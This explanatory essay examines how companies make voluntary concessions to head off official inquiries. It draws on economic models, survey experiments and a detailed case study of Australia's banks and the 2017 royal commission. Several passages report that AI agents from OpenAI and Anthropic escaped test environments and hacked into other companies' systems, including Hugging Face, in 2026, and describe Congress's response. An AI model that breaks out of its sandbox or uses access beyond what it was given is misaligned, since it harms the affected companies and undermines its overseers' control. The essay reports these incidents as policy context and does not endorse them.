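# Voluntary concessions made to head off formal inquiries, and the case of AI companies

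## What does it mean to head off an inquiry?

Companies that face calls for an official investigation often announce reforms before anyone opens one. On September 24, 2017, for example, Australia's four largest banks announced that they would stop charging other banks' customers A$2 to withdraw cash from their machines. The opposition Labor party was then calling for a royal commission into banking, a public inquiry with the power to make bankers testify. SBS's *Big four banks scrap ATM withdrawal fee* (2017) reported that Labor's leader said the decision was no reason to ease off. Tobacco, chemical and social media companies have also made promises while politicians debated what to do about them, and the companies that train the most capable AI models have done the same since July 2023.

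A *concession* is a visible change or promise that a firm makes when no law requires it. This excludes legal settlements, because a firm that breaks a settlement order can face penalties. A *formal inquiry* is an official investigation with a set remit, usually with *compulsory powers*, meaning legal powers to make people testify or hand over documents. *Preemption* is a strategy of acting first, with either good changes or empty ones, so that an inquiry or a law seems unnecessary. *Deflection* is a concession that lowers demand for an inquiry but leaves the disputed conduct largely unchanged. *Reform* is a concession that changes the disputed conduct and lasts after the pressure has passed.

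### Kinds of inquiry and their powers

An Australian royal commission begins when the Governor-General, on the government's advice, issues letters patent, a formal document that appoints the commissioners and sets out what they are to investigate. The decision to hold one is political, so a firm can hope to make one look unnecessary. Once a commission exists, the *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (as compiled in March 2026) lets a commissioner summon witnesses, take evidence on oath, and demand documents or written statements by a set date. A witness faces up to two years in prison for staying away or withholding a document without a reasonable excuse, or for refusing to answer a relevant question, and up to five years for knowingly giving false evidence. Some commissions can also ask a judge for a search warrant if they suspect that someone would hide or destroy material on receiving a summons.

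In many other settings, witnesses can refuse to answer a question because the answer might incriminate them. Under the Act, they can do so only if a charge or penalty proceeding on that matter is already under way. In exchange, courts cannot use a person's evidence against them, except in a prosecution under the Act itself. This protection covers only natural persons, not companies. Companies still have some protection, because no witness has to disclose a secret manufacturing process and a commission may hear evidence about a firm's finances in private.

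In the United States, congressional committees investigate through hearings and depositions, which are sworn interviews that staff can conduct in private. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes staff contacts and voluntary answers to requests as the "unseen but predominant" part of congressional investigations. Every standing committee can back its requests with a subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce documents, on matters within its jurisdiction. In the House, most committee chairs can issue one alone. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do so without the consent of the senior minority member.

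Enforcing a subpoena is harder than issuing one. Willful defiance is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department claims discretion over whether to prosecute, and a conviction does not necessarily produce the documents. The House or Senate can instead authorize a lawsuit. If the court orders the witness to comply, further defiance can lead to contempt of court, and the committee is more likely to get what it asked for.

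Two episodes from 2026 show the difference between a request and an order. In July, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies' systems. In August, a group of House Democrats wrote to both companies with questions about the incidents and said that Congress should hold hearings (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). The letters could not compel answers. In September, a Senate subcommittee invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify. He declined, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley (cited in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Declining an invitation carries no penalty, but the chair of the full committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, had the power to subpoena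 a witness without the minority's consent.

Regulators have compulsory powers too. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2025), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, describes several of its own. In competition cases it can subpoena testimony and existing documents. In consumer protection cases it uses a civil investigative demand, which can also require a company to write reports and answer questions. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order a company to answer written questions about its business and conduct for a general study, with no specific law enforcement purpose. A company that ignores such an order can owe a penalty for each day of default. The FTC calls all of these powers compulsory process, meaning that a court can order the recipient to comply.

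For the public, the drawback of an FTC investigation is that the agency usually keeps it private until it files a complaint. The agency may publish parts of what it collects if disclosure would serve the public interest, as it did in a 2016 report on companies that make money by asserting patents, but it has no general duty to do so.

Federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, to investigate aircraft accidents or have them investigated. The statute, published on govinfo, uses the words "shall investigate", so nobody has to win a political argument for an inquiry after each crash. An airline that announced new safety rules the next morning would still face the investigation. The statute also lets the board subpoena witnesses and evidence and inspect any record or facility related to the accident.

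The board relies heavily on the companies involved but sets the rules for their participation. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that company participants sign, bars them from withholding any relevant information. Companies may send technical experts to help gather facts, but nobody in a legal position may take part. Companies may also submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff conduct the analysis independently. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months. It then publishes a report on the probable cause, but it does not investigate crimes. Its staff press regulators, manufacturers and others to adopt its safety recommendations.

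Governments can also head off an inquiry, because they choose what form it takes. A minister who wants to avoid a royal commission can announce a review with weaker powers and hope that the announcement satisfies enough people. There can also be honest reasons for a lighter review. In 2009 the Australian government asked the Australian Law Reform Commission whether the country needed an alternative to royal commissions that would be more flexible, less formal and more cost-effective.

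### What an inquiry yields that a promise does not

A company that makes a promise chooses its subject and wording, and the promise is usually about future conduct. In an inquiry, somebody else picks the questions, which are mostly about what has already happened. The most important product of an inquiry is often the documents it obtains. In a 1927 ruling quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US Supreme Court observed that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete." Even a truthful account of an incident published by a company can leave out the memo in which an engineer predicted it.

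Sworn testimony adds a personal risk for witnesses, because false statements to a congressional investigation can be a crime, even in a private deposition. Depositions also let staff test a witness's story before a public hearing. Ted Lieu (2025), a Democratic congressman from California, argued for turning the House's task force on AI into a select committee partly because it could put witnesses under oath, hold public hearings and employ dedicated staff.

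Inquiries also influence later laws. *Responding To Crisis*, by the barristers' chambers Six St James Hall, reports that after the insurer HIH failed in Australia's largest corporate collapse, a royal commission made 61 recommendations on matters including corporate governance, financial reporting and insurance regulation. A company's own statement about its failures is unlikely to cover as much, since many of the remedies are outside its control.

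An inquiry can help people who later sue, but its value to them is easy to overstate. Australian courts cannot use what a person tells a royal commission against that person. In the United States, the federal statute on NTSB reports bars the use of any part of a report in civil suits for damages arising from the accident, but the NTSB warns participants that factual information from an investigation may eventually reach a courtroom. An injured person therefore often comes away from an inquiry with knowledge of what happened and which records to ask for, rather than a finished case.

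### Inquiries, laws and federal override of state law

A firm that heads off an inquiry keeps facts hidden, while one that heads off a law avoids a duty. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress introduced in September 2026, illustrates the difference. The breach in the title of Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) is OpenAI's July incident, in which the company's agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The bill would direct a federal standards agency to publish standards and guidelines for deploying AI agents securely. If the bill failed, the country would lose those standards but would know as much about the July incident as before. Conversely, a thorough investigation of the incident would not by itself oblige any company to change its practices.

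Inquiries and laws are connected in practice, because the findings of an inquiry can become the case for a law. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026) calls for an investigation aimed at regulation. A firm that avoids an investigation may therefore also avoid a later legal duty. A firm could also try to head off an inquiry by accepting a mild law, in the hope that legislators will stop asking about the past.

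American lawyers use "preemption" to mean something different, a federal law that displaces state law. "Federal override of state law" is a clearer name. A company might lobby for an override because it wants one national rule or expects the national rule to be weaker. Either way, Congress makes the change, so it is not a concession by the company, and it does not necessarily stop anyone from investigating.

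### Three separate questions

Arguments about these episodes tend to conflate why the company acted, whether the change had substance, and what happened to the inquiry. Within a day of the banks' decision to drop their cash-machine fee, people disagreed about the motive. The Commonwealth Bank, which moved first, cited customers' unhappiness. The Treasurer, Scott Morrison, said the government had been pressuring the banks, while a Greens senator, Peter Whish-Wilson, credited the threat of a royal commission and public anger over multiple scandals. The Australian Bankers' Association's *Major banks abolish ATM fees* (2017) presented the decision as the latest in "a suite of initiatives" for customers. Han's *Australian banks agree to scrap controversial 'foreign ATM' withdrawal fees*, written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, said the banks wanted to "ward off a royal commission," but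 gave no source for this. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

None of them shows whether the change was worthwhile. Customers who stopped paying A$2 were better off, whatever the bankers' motives were. But the test of a concession's substance is whether it addresses the conduct in dispute. Even a genuine concession can fail that test, and free withdrawals did, because they did nothing about the scandals that Whish-Wilson mentioned.

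What happened to the inquiry is a separate matter again. A government may drop the idea because a firm has changed its ways, or because an election or some other crisis has taken over its agenda. Leaving motive aside, the other two questions give four possible outcomes:

| | Inquiry averted or delayed | Inquiry went ahead without delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Disputed conduct changed, and the change lasted** | Reform that may have forestalled the inquiry. The public gets better conduct but may not learn what went wrong before. | Reform alongside an inquiry. Investigators can check the change and document the past. |
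| **Disputed conduct stayed largely the same** | Deflection, if the concession is what lowered demand for the inquiry. | A failed concession. The facts may come out anyway. |

The top left box is the hardest to judge. People who mainly want the conduct to stop may think the bargain is good, but people who have already been harmed and need to know how may not. Cases can also move between boxes, because a pledge that looks like reform at first can later lapse, and a government that has refused an inquiry can change its mind. Any judgment about a case should therefore say when it was made.

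### What counts as a case

An episode counts as an attempt to head off an inquiry only if there is a live threat, a concession, and some evidence connecting them. A threat is live when somebody who can start an inquiry, or has a realistic prospect of gaining that power, is openly considering one. A critical editorial is not enough. The House Democrats' letters of August 2026 are a borderline example because their signatories were in the minority and could not schedule committee hearings themselves.

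The link between the threat and the concession is usually the hardest part to prove. Timing alone is weak evidence, because a company under sustained criticism often announces improvements, and some will fall close to a threat by chance. An opponent's word is not much better. Whish-Wilson, for example, wanted a royal commission and had good reason to say that the prospect of one was already working. The evidence is stronger if the company argues that its changes have made an inquiry unnecessary, or if a minister cites those changes when refusing one. Internal documents that discuss the threat and the concession together are stronger still.

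Such documents often become public only when someone compels a company to produce them. A firm that heads off every inquiry and lawsuit may therefore leave little proof that it did so. The best-documented cases will tend to be those where the strategy eventually failed, so they don't reliably show how often it succeeds.

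## Why do firms concede early, and does it lower demand for public action?

Firms rarely publish their reasons for making a concession, so economists work out when an early concession would benefit a firm, then check whether firms behave that way. Political scientists and legal scholars have also run survey experiments to see how people react when companies promise to fix a problem themselves.

Many concessions may have nothing to do with politics, since the usual explanation for companies doing more than the law requires is that it attracts customers and staff. Malhotra (2019), a political economist at Stanford's business school, notes that some research casts doubt on this, because consumers often care more about price than about a firm's good works. He argues that some firms are instead trying to weaken support for stricter rules. For example, Juul, which makes nicotine vaping devices,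 restricted store sales of sweet and fruity flavors, and he thinks it did so to prevent something harsher, such as a ban on all flavored products.

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, cite a theory that some companies instead adopt costly measures to trigger tougher regulation, because a strict law would hurt their rivals more than it hurts them. A firm that concedes early may therefore want less regulation, want more of it, or not be thinking about regulation at all.

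### A model of early concessions

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, built a model around the cost of political action. People who want a stricter rule have to learn about the problem, find allies, raise money and lobby. If all this costs more than the rule would be worth to them, they will put up with the problem. The model has three steps:

1. The firms in an industry choose a voluntary standard, which may be no standard at all.
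2. The public sees what the firms have done and decides whether to pay the cost of organizing.
3. Policy is set. If the public has organized, it can push for a mandatory standard while the firms push back. If it has not, the voluntary standard stands.

Write B(voluntary) for the value of the voluntary standard to the public, B(mandated) for the value of the standard that the government would impose, and K for the cost of organizing. The public organizes only if

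B(mandated) − B(voluntary) > K

The left side is what people would gain by replacing the firms' standard with the government's. The firms can work this out in advance, so they can offer just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble. Suppose a mandated standard is worth 100 to the public. The smallest concession that keeps people from organizing then depends on K:

| Cost of organizing (K) | Smallest sufficient concession | What the public would net by organizing |
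|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 or more | 0 | 0 or less |

If organizing costs 30, a concession worth 70 is enough, because the remaining gain of 30 does not exceed the cost of pursuing it. If organizing costs 70, a concession worth 30 is enough. The problem is equally bad in both cases, but firms offer less in the second because their critics are harder to mobilize, as they might be when millions of strangers each suffer a small harm.

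Economists have long studied how an established company keeps a competitor out of its market, for example by building so much capacity that a newcomer would lose money. The firms in this model similarly want to keep the public out of politics, but they do it by making people better off, so that staying out becomes the better choice.

This can leave firms better off without making the public worse off. In the second row of the table, the public gets 70 from the concession, the same as it would get from fighting for a mandated standard after subtracting the cost of the fight. The firms avoid both the stricter standard and the expense of lobbying against it. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation, if it happens, is a Pareto improvement, meaning it leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. Their calculation includes the costs of influencing policy, and much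 of the benefit comes from avoiding them. But the firms keep nearly all of the gain, since they have no reason to offer more than the minimum.

The condition also helps explain why firms would concede *early*. Money that campaigners have already spent no longer counts in their decision about whether to continue. If organizing costs 30 in total and they have spent 20, only 10 remains, and a concession must now be worth 90 to stop them. Once they have spent all 30, it must be worth the full 100. Each unit a firm adds to K, the cost of organizing, reduces the concession it needs to make by one unit, so a firm might prefer to keep its critics uninformed or divided.

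The example assumes that the concession will last, which favors the firms. If people think a promise worth 70 has an even chance of surviving, they should value it at about 35. That leaves a gap of 65, more than enough to justify a campaign costing 30. A firm that wants to forestall action therefore has to make its promise believable as well as large, unless the public overlooks the risk that it will lapse.

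Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They could not observe the threat of regulation directly, so they estimated it from membership in conservation groups, reasoning that people who already belong to such groups are easier to mobilize. They found that a greater threat, measured this way, led firms to reduce their toxic releases.

This evidence concerns what firms did rather than what they said they intended, and it supports the first half of the argument, that firms clean up when they have more to fear. It is weaker evidence of their motive, because members of conservation groups can also complain to newspapers, boycott products or press officials to enforce existing laws. Any of these might lead a factory to cut its releases even if no new law were likely. A fall in releases also does not show that the firms won lighter regulation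 by cutting them.

### When the public does not know how bad the problem is

The simple version of the model assumes that people know what a mandated standard would be worth to them. People who call for an inquiry often do not know this, which is one reason they want an inquiry. An extension of the worked example can cover their situation, but it is only an illustration and does not come from Maxwell and colleagues.

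Suppose again that the public values a mandated standard at 100, that organizing costs 30, and that the firms offer a concession worth 70. Nobody organizes. Now suppose the misconduct was far more widespread than outsiders realized, so the standard is really worth 160, but only an inquiry could establish this. The concession then leaves 90 unmet, three times the cost of organizing, so an informed public would act unless the firms offered 130. A firm that knows the true figure can therefore concede much less by settling before anyone investigates.

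An inquiry could also vindicate the firms. If investigators found that the true value was only 80, a concession of 70 would leave a gap of 10, and the public would be right not to demand further action.

A public that thought carefully would not necessarily lose interest in an inquiry after a concession. Suppose people see a one-in-four chance that the true value is 160 and a three-in-four chance that it is 80, for an average of 100. Before any concession, they would organize either way, since even 80 is well above the cost of 30, so an inquiry would not change what they did. After a concession of 70, they would organize only if they learned that the value was 160, and would then come out 60 ahead. A one-in-four chance of gaining 60 makes the inquiry worth 15 to them, whereas before the concession it was worth nothing as a guide to action.

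With these numbers, the concession makes an inquiry *more* useful. If people stop asking for inquiries once a firm has conceded something, they are probably not reasoning this way. They may take the concession as a sign that the problem was small, or they may have only wanted the problem fixed and feel that it has been.

### Delay, and the role of an active regulator

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, activists who can organize a boycott, and a government regulator responding to one another over time, instead of each moving once. It finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves on administrative costs but also causes delays.

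The likely explanation is that each side has a reason to wait. A regulator who would otherwise act at once may wait because the firm might solve the problem at no public expense, and the firm may wait because the regulator might never act. The disputed conduct continues in the meantime. If it does the public 5 units of harm a month, a year of waiting does 60, which offsets most of the benefit of a concession worth 70. The three-step model does not include this harm.

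Egorov and Harstad also found that who benefits from boycotts and self-regulation depends on whether a regulator is active. Without one, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and hurts the firms, since they would have preferred to change nothing. When a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to forestall public regulation. The availability of boycotts and self-regulation then helps firms and hurts activists, who might otherwise have got a binding rule.

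The same promise can therefore be a victory for campaigners in one country and a defeat in another, depending on what the government would have done without it. Anyone judging a concession has to estimate what that would have been, which is hard to do and easy to bias toward the conclusion one already favors. Egorov and Harstad say their model is consistent with broad patterns, such as more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe. Those regions differ in many other ways, so the pattern supports the model only weakly.

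### Why an industry's promise is fragile

An industry's concession is often a promise by many competitors rather than by a single actor, as with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety and environmental program. Each company would like the others to keep the promise while it acts as a *free rider*, enjoying the goodwill the promise earns without bearing its cost.

Suppose keeping the promise costs each of ten similar firms 5, while a mandated standard would cost each of them 9. All ten are better off if the promise holds. But a firm that cheats pays nothing if nobody reacts, and 9 if its cheating triggers the standard. Cheating is therefore the cheaper choice whenever the firm thinks the chance of triggering the standard is below five in nine, about 56 percent. Most firms in a large industry would put the chance much lower. If all ten reason this way, the promise collapses and they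 all pay 9.

Journalists and politicians would notice if a very large company dropped out, so it may keep its promise even while smaller rivals cheat, and it has a strong interest in making them comply. An industry can try to prevent cheating by monitoring its members and expelling those that cheat, but this costs money too, and expelling a member publicly also shows that the promise was not working.

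Firms that concede first can face an extra penalty. Dana and Nadler mention research suggesting that a company that gives in to activists sometimes becomes more receptive to their later demands. They also cite work by the economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell on how regulators may expect stricter compliance from firms that have advertised their environmental virtue. A company that expects this treatment has a reason to wait for others to move. The public may then get a weak promise that every firm can accept, or no promise at all.

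### Do promises make people want fewer rules?

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that a promise by half of an industry's members is much less persuasive than a promise by all of them, which makes the free-rider problem more serious for the industry. They ran experiments on groups that often demand environmental rules, namely voters, government officials and environmental activists, whom they reached with help from Audubon, a bird conservation organization.

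The experiments covered six environmental issues. Participants first said how much they supported a strict government measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then read about ways companies might regulate themselves and answered the same question again.

The descriptions of the companies' efforts differed in depth and breadth. In the deep version on plastic packaging, companies made sure their containers were 70 percent recycled content, compared with 30 percent in the shallow version. Every company in the industry took part in the broad version, but only half did in the narrow version.

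Relatively modest voluntary programs reduced support for the strict measures in all three groups. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one committed to do. Malhotra describes simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when every company made a shallow commitment, and 4 percent when every company made a deep one. In his words, "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective," where greenwashing means making a show of environmental concern while doing little about it.

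These percentages measure how often supporters of regulation won in a simulation, not how many people changed their minds. If opinion is evenly divided, a shift of a few points can turn most wins into losses, so the drop from 68 percent to 4 percent could reflect a much smaller change in individual attitudes.

Descriptions of the breadth finding also vary. An earlier version of the work, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), said that the voluntary programs dissuaded people only when nearly all companies in an industry joined. The published article says that the effect was strongest when all of them did. On either account, conspicuous holdouts greatly reduce the political benefit that the other companies get from their promise.

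Dana and Nadler's results suggest the opposite. They ran two studies on practices that companies have adopted while politicians argue about them, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. The project behind the studies, described in the American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, used McDonald's as an example. If the company stops selling eggs from caged hens, its customers might become more willing to support a law against cages, or they might conclude that no law is needed.

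Dana and Nadler found that a company's announcement that it is adopting a practice can increase support for legislation requiring it, though the effect varies with a person's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, summarize the result as a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives. ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is a common label for this kind of corporate effort. Perhaps conservatives worry more than others that a rule would harm business, and are reassured when a large company follows it voluntarily. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

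### What might reconcile the two results

The two teams asked about different promises. Malhotra and colleagues found their clearest effect when a whole industry acted, while Dana and Nadler studied announcements that a single company might make. One company's change of policy shows that a practice is affordable but leaves the rest of the industry unchanged. When every company changes, people have more reason to think the problem has gone away. In the model, an industry-wide promise raises B(voluntary) a great deal, while a single company's promise raises it only slightly.

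The laws also differed. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require other firms to do what one firm was already doing. Malhotra and colleagues asked about much more drastic measures, with companies offering recycled packaging as an alternative to a total ban on plastic packaging. The first kind of promise could easily seem to strengthen the case for a law, while the second could make a ban look excessive.

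Kim and colleagues tried to settle the question with two further experiments, which used real companies and pledges and a representative sample of more than 2,800 people in the US. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's efforts to reduce plastic waste, and some learned that the company supported or opposed a bill to create a refundable deposit on bottles. Coca-Cola has done both in different places, so the researchers did not have to deceive anyone. Reading about the company's efforts had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. It improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility, but did not make the company meaningfully better at persuading them for or against the bill.

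In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these insecticides, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, to make it easier to oppose.

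Support for regulation was about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale among people who had read about Walmart than among people who had not. It rose by about 5 points when the same people were compared before and after reading. The researchers considered these differences too small to matter much in practice.

The small overall effect seems to combine two larger, opposing effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, and this belief tended to go with more support for them. But they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which went with less support. Kim and colleagues say their results are consistent with two competing mechanisms. That caution is appropriate because they randomly assigned who read about Walmart but not what each reader concluded, so the links between these beliefs and support for the rules are only correlations.

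The two mechanisms could explain why earlier researchers disagreed. A promise by a single well-known company may mainly show that a rule is feasible, while one by a whole industry may mainly suggest that a rule is unnecessary. However, when Kim and colleagues repeated the industry-wide experiment of Malhotra and colleagues, they found no significant effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, which was only marginally significant. So the number of companies making a promise may matter less than the original experiments implied, at least for ordinary voters. The repeat did not cover activists or officials.

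Swiss research is also divided. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) used a national referendum to study support for rules on how Swiss firms act in other countries, and found that voluntary initiatives can reduce it. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment run shortly before another Swiss referendum, on a climate law. Offering people the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund did not make them less supportive of climate regulation, and may have made them slightly more supportive. A repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. The experiment measured political donations, a more demanding test than a survey answer, as well as voting intentions. But participants were choosing their own investments, not reacting to a company's promise, so the result bears only indirectly on corporate concessions.

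The surveys are a less direct test of the economic model than they might appear, because saying yes to a survey question takes almost no effort. In the model, anyone who can act without effort (K = 0) keeps supporting a better standard until the firms offer everything it would deliver. Concessions in the model work by making action not worth the effort, without changing what people want. Kim and colleagues' small effects are therefore compatible with the model, since people might tell a researcher that they still want a law but never write to their representative about it. A better test would count letters, donations or volunteers before and after a concession.

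### From rules to inquiries

These experiments concern rules, and none of them measured support for an inquiry. There are reasons to expect different results for inquiries, but they do not all point in the same direction.

The belief that a problem is already being fixed should matter less to people who mainly want to know what happened. Some may read a concession as an admission and want an investigation more. But a visible change could well satisfy people who see an inquiry mainly as a way to stop the conduct. An experiment could test this by describing alleged misconduct to all participants, telling a random half that the company had announced a reform, and asking everyone separately whether they support an investigation and whether they support a new law.

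Public opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure, since ministers and committee chairs decide whether to open an inquiry. Malhotra and colleagues' finding that government officials responded to voluntary programs is therefore more relevant than any result about voters, although those officials, too, were considering environmental rules. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments reveal little about whether voluntary efforts make firms more credible when they lobby regulators directly, or lead activist groups to target companies instead of laws. A concession that changes few voters' minds could still prevent an inquiry if it gives a reluctant minister a respectable reason to refuse one.

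## Did the Australian banks' reforms delay a royal commission?

From April 2016, Australia's banks argued that reform was already under way and that a royal commission would only hinder it. In November 2017 the four largest banks asked for an inquiry themselves. The commission that followed used its compulsory powers on them for a year, so we can compare what the industry conceded with what investigators then found.

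### The threat and the banks' response

Public pressure for a royal commission grew out of scandals in financial advice. In July 2014, after reports of fraud, forgery and a cover-up in the Commonwealth Bank's financial planning division, Essential Report's poll *Royal Commission* (2014) found that 73 percent of people thought a royal commission was needed. But in June 2015, senators from both the governing Liberal-National coalition and the Labor opposition voted against one, as the Treasurer, Scott Morrison, recalled in the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Melbourne* (2016).

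Labor changed its position on April 8, 2016, with an election approaching. It promised a two-year, A$53 million commission to examine how widespread illegal and unethical behavior was in financial services and whether regulators could detect and prevent it (Labor 2016). Morrison rejected the idea the same day, saying that the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, already had greater powers than a royal commission.

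Thirteen days later the banks announced a reform program. The Australian Bankers' Association's *Banks act to strengthen community trust* (2016) listed six measures: an independent review of sales commissions, a customer advocate in each bank, better protection for whistleblowers, a register of employees who had broken the law or a code of conduct, an early review of the industry's code of practice, and support for a better-funded ASIC. The government had announced more money and powers for ASIC the same week, according to SBS News' *Besieged banks flag their own major review*.

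Evidence beyond timing links this program to the threat of a royal commission. In a speech on the day of the announcement, the Commonwealth Bank's chief executive, Ian Narev, called a royal commission "bad policy" and said it would achieve nothing that strong regulators could not. He added that in nine years on the bank's executive committee he had not heard one discussion that made him worry about scrutiny. The speech appears in the Australian Treasury's *FOI 2239 documents* (2019), released under freedom of information law. In October 2016 the bankers' association used the program as an argument against a commission. In *Sharp drop in support for bank royal commission* (2016), its chief executive said that most people who wanted banks to improve wanted "action now", not in two or three years' time, and that the industry was providing it.

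### What the banks changed

The most substantial part of the program was the review of pay. The association asked Stephen Sedgwick, a former head of the Australian public service, to examine whether bonuses and commissions in retail banking led staff to sell customers products they did not need. He reported in April 2017 with 21 recommendations. According to Investor Daily, one was to limit sales to 33 percent of an employee's performance score. Another was to abolish bonuses that rose on a sliding scale with sales volume, which can make the last few sales of a period the most valuable to the person making them. The banks accepted all 21 recommendations, with a 2020 deadline for carrying them out.

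The Australian Banking Association's *Submission to Royal Commission into Misconduct in the Banking, Superannuation and Financial Services Industry* (2018) describes what became of the rest. (The association had changed its name slightly by then.) A consultant, Phil Khoury, reviewed the code of practice and made 99 recommendations. The banks rewrote the code, which remained voluntary, and in March 2018 it was awaiting ASIC's approval. Banks appointed customer advocates and adopted common principles on whistleblowing. They concluded that privacy law and other legal obstacles meant the register of problem employees would need legislation, so they dropped it and agreed on procedures for checking references instead.

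The association also hired a former Commonwealth auditor-general, Ian McPhee, to publish quarterly progress reports. By January 2018, 21 months after the announcement, six of the 13 planned measures were complete. This was slow for a program promoted mainly for its speed, although changing the pay of thousands of employees was bound to take longer than writing a set of principles.

The big banks ended cash-machine fees in September 2017, a change that was quicker and easier to understand. It also cost them substantial revenue. Han reported that they had collected more than US$395 million from the fees in the previous year, and that Morrison warned them to absorb the loss themselves.

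### The government's own substitute

The government also made a concession. In 2016 the Treasurer asked a committee of the House of Representatives to examine the four major banks at least once a year, and later Treasurers have renewed that mandate, according to the House Standing Committee on Economics' *Chapter 1*. Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull could then point to bank chiefs answering questions in public. The Conversation's *The banking story has a way to run for Malcolm Turnbull* reported in August 2016 that people saw the plan as little more than a token.

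The committee's first report, released that November, recommended that banks dismiss and publicly name senior executives responsible for significant breaches. It also called for a banking tribunal rather than a royal commission. The committee's Labor members dissented. They wrote that the government had set up the inquiry "to avoid a royal commission" (The New Daily, 2016) and called the process a "stage-managed circus."

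The committee's later work gives Labor's complaint some support, though Labor had an obvious interest in making it. According to APO, an online archive of policy research, the committee's third report, in December 2017, made four new recommendations, on debit card payments, the pricing of interest-only mortgages, credit reporting and the procedures of the financial intelligence agency. These were reasonable subjects for a committee, but none concerned the misconduct that dominated the royal commission's hearings on financial advice four months later.

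### Nine days in November 2017

On November 21, 2017, the bankers' association was still arguing against a commission. In *Major banking reform and change is already under way* (2017), it said that banks had cooperated with 37 reviews, investigations and inquiries since the global financial crisis, and that a commission could weaken the confidence of the foreign investors who lend to the banks.

By then the government was losing control over whether there would be an inquiry. Parliament can set one up by passing a law, and an earlier bill to do so had passed the Senate. According to Banking Day's *Crossbenchers, Labor one vote away from a new banking inquiry*, that bill needed only one government member to switch sides in the House, but George Christensen, a Nationals member who had threatened to do so, backed down. Barry O'Sullivan, a Nationals senator, had since drafted another bill. Christensen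 supported it, and a second Nationals member in the House said he was likely to support it too. Two government members were also out of parliament, fighting by-elections after a dispute over their citizenship. On November 28, The Conversation reported that the bill appeared to have enough votes to pass both houses. Turnbull repeated that day that there would be no royal commission.

The following evening Ken Henry, the chairman of National Australia Bank and a former head of the Treasury, emailed Morrison a draft letter on behalf of the four major banks. The signed version arrived at 7:28 the next morning. The banks still called further inquiries "unwarranted" but said that political uncertainty was hurting confidence in the financial system. They said the government should now set up an inquiry, led by a former judge, that would cover insurers and pension funds as well as banks and replace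 other inquiries as far as practicable.

*This letter from the big banks helped shape the royal commission* (Long, 2019) reported that the banks had asked Morrison to vet the draft. The emails show that he received it in advance, "further to our discussions," but not that he changed it. The two versions differ notably only in the sentence that counts past inquiries, where the banks changed the period covered but kept the total at 51. Nine days earlier their association had put the number at 37, and by March 2018 it was at least 57. The counts most likely included different things, but a number that varies this much is weak evidence of how closely anyone had examined the banks.

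Turnbull announced the royal commission that morning, November 30. Morrison called it "regrettable but necessary." Turnbull promised that a judge or former judge would lead it, that its remit would include insurers and pension funds, and that its final report would be due by February 1, 2019 (Turnbull 2017, *Press Conference with the Hon. Scott Morrison MP, Treasurer*). This was close to what the banks had asked for, except that existing reviews would continue. The alternative was O'Sullivan's inquiry, which would have answered to parliament rather than to the government. The banks could no longer avoid an inquiry, so their letter was a second preemptive move, made in the hope of influencing which inquiry they got.

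### What the commission found

In *Australia gets its royal commission*, Euromoney doubted that a year of hearings would expose much that was not already public. The commissioner, Kenneth Hayne, a former judge of Australia's highest court, made 76 recommendations. The most damaging evidence he heard concerned *fees for no service*, charges for ongoing financial advice that customers never received.

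The practice was already public by October 2016, when ASIC estimated that compensation would exceed A$178 million for about 200,000 customers. Hayne's *Final Report* (2019) put the total at A$850 million or more for the four major banks and AMP, a large wealth manager. Part of the increase would probably have emerged anyway, since the firms had already paid or agreed to pay over A$216 million by January 2018, before the hearings began. The A$850 million total also includes customers of the firms' pension funds, so it may not cover exactly the same people as ASIC's estimate.

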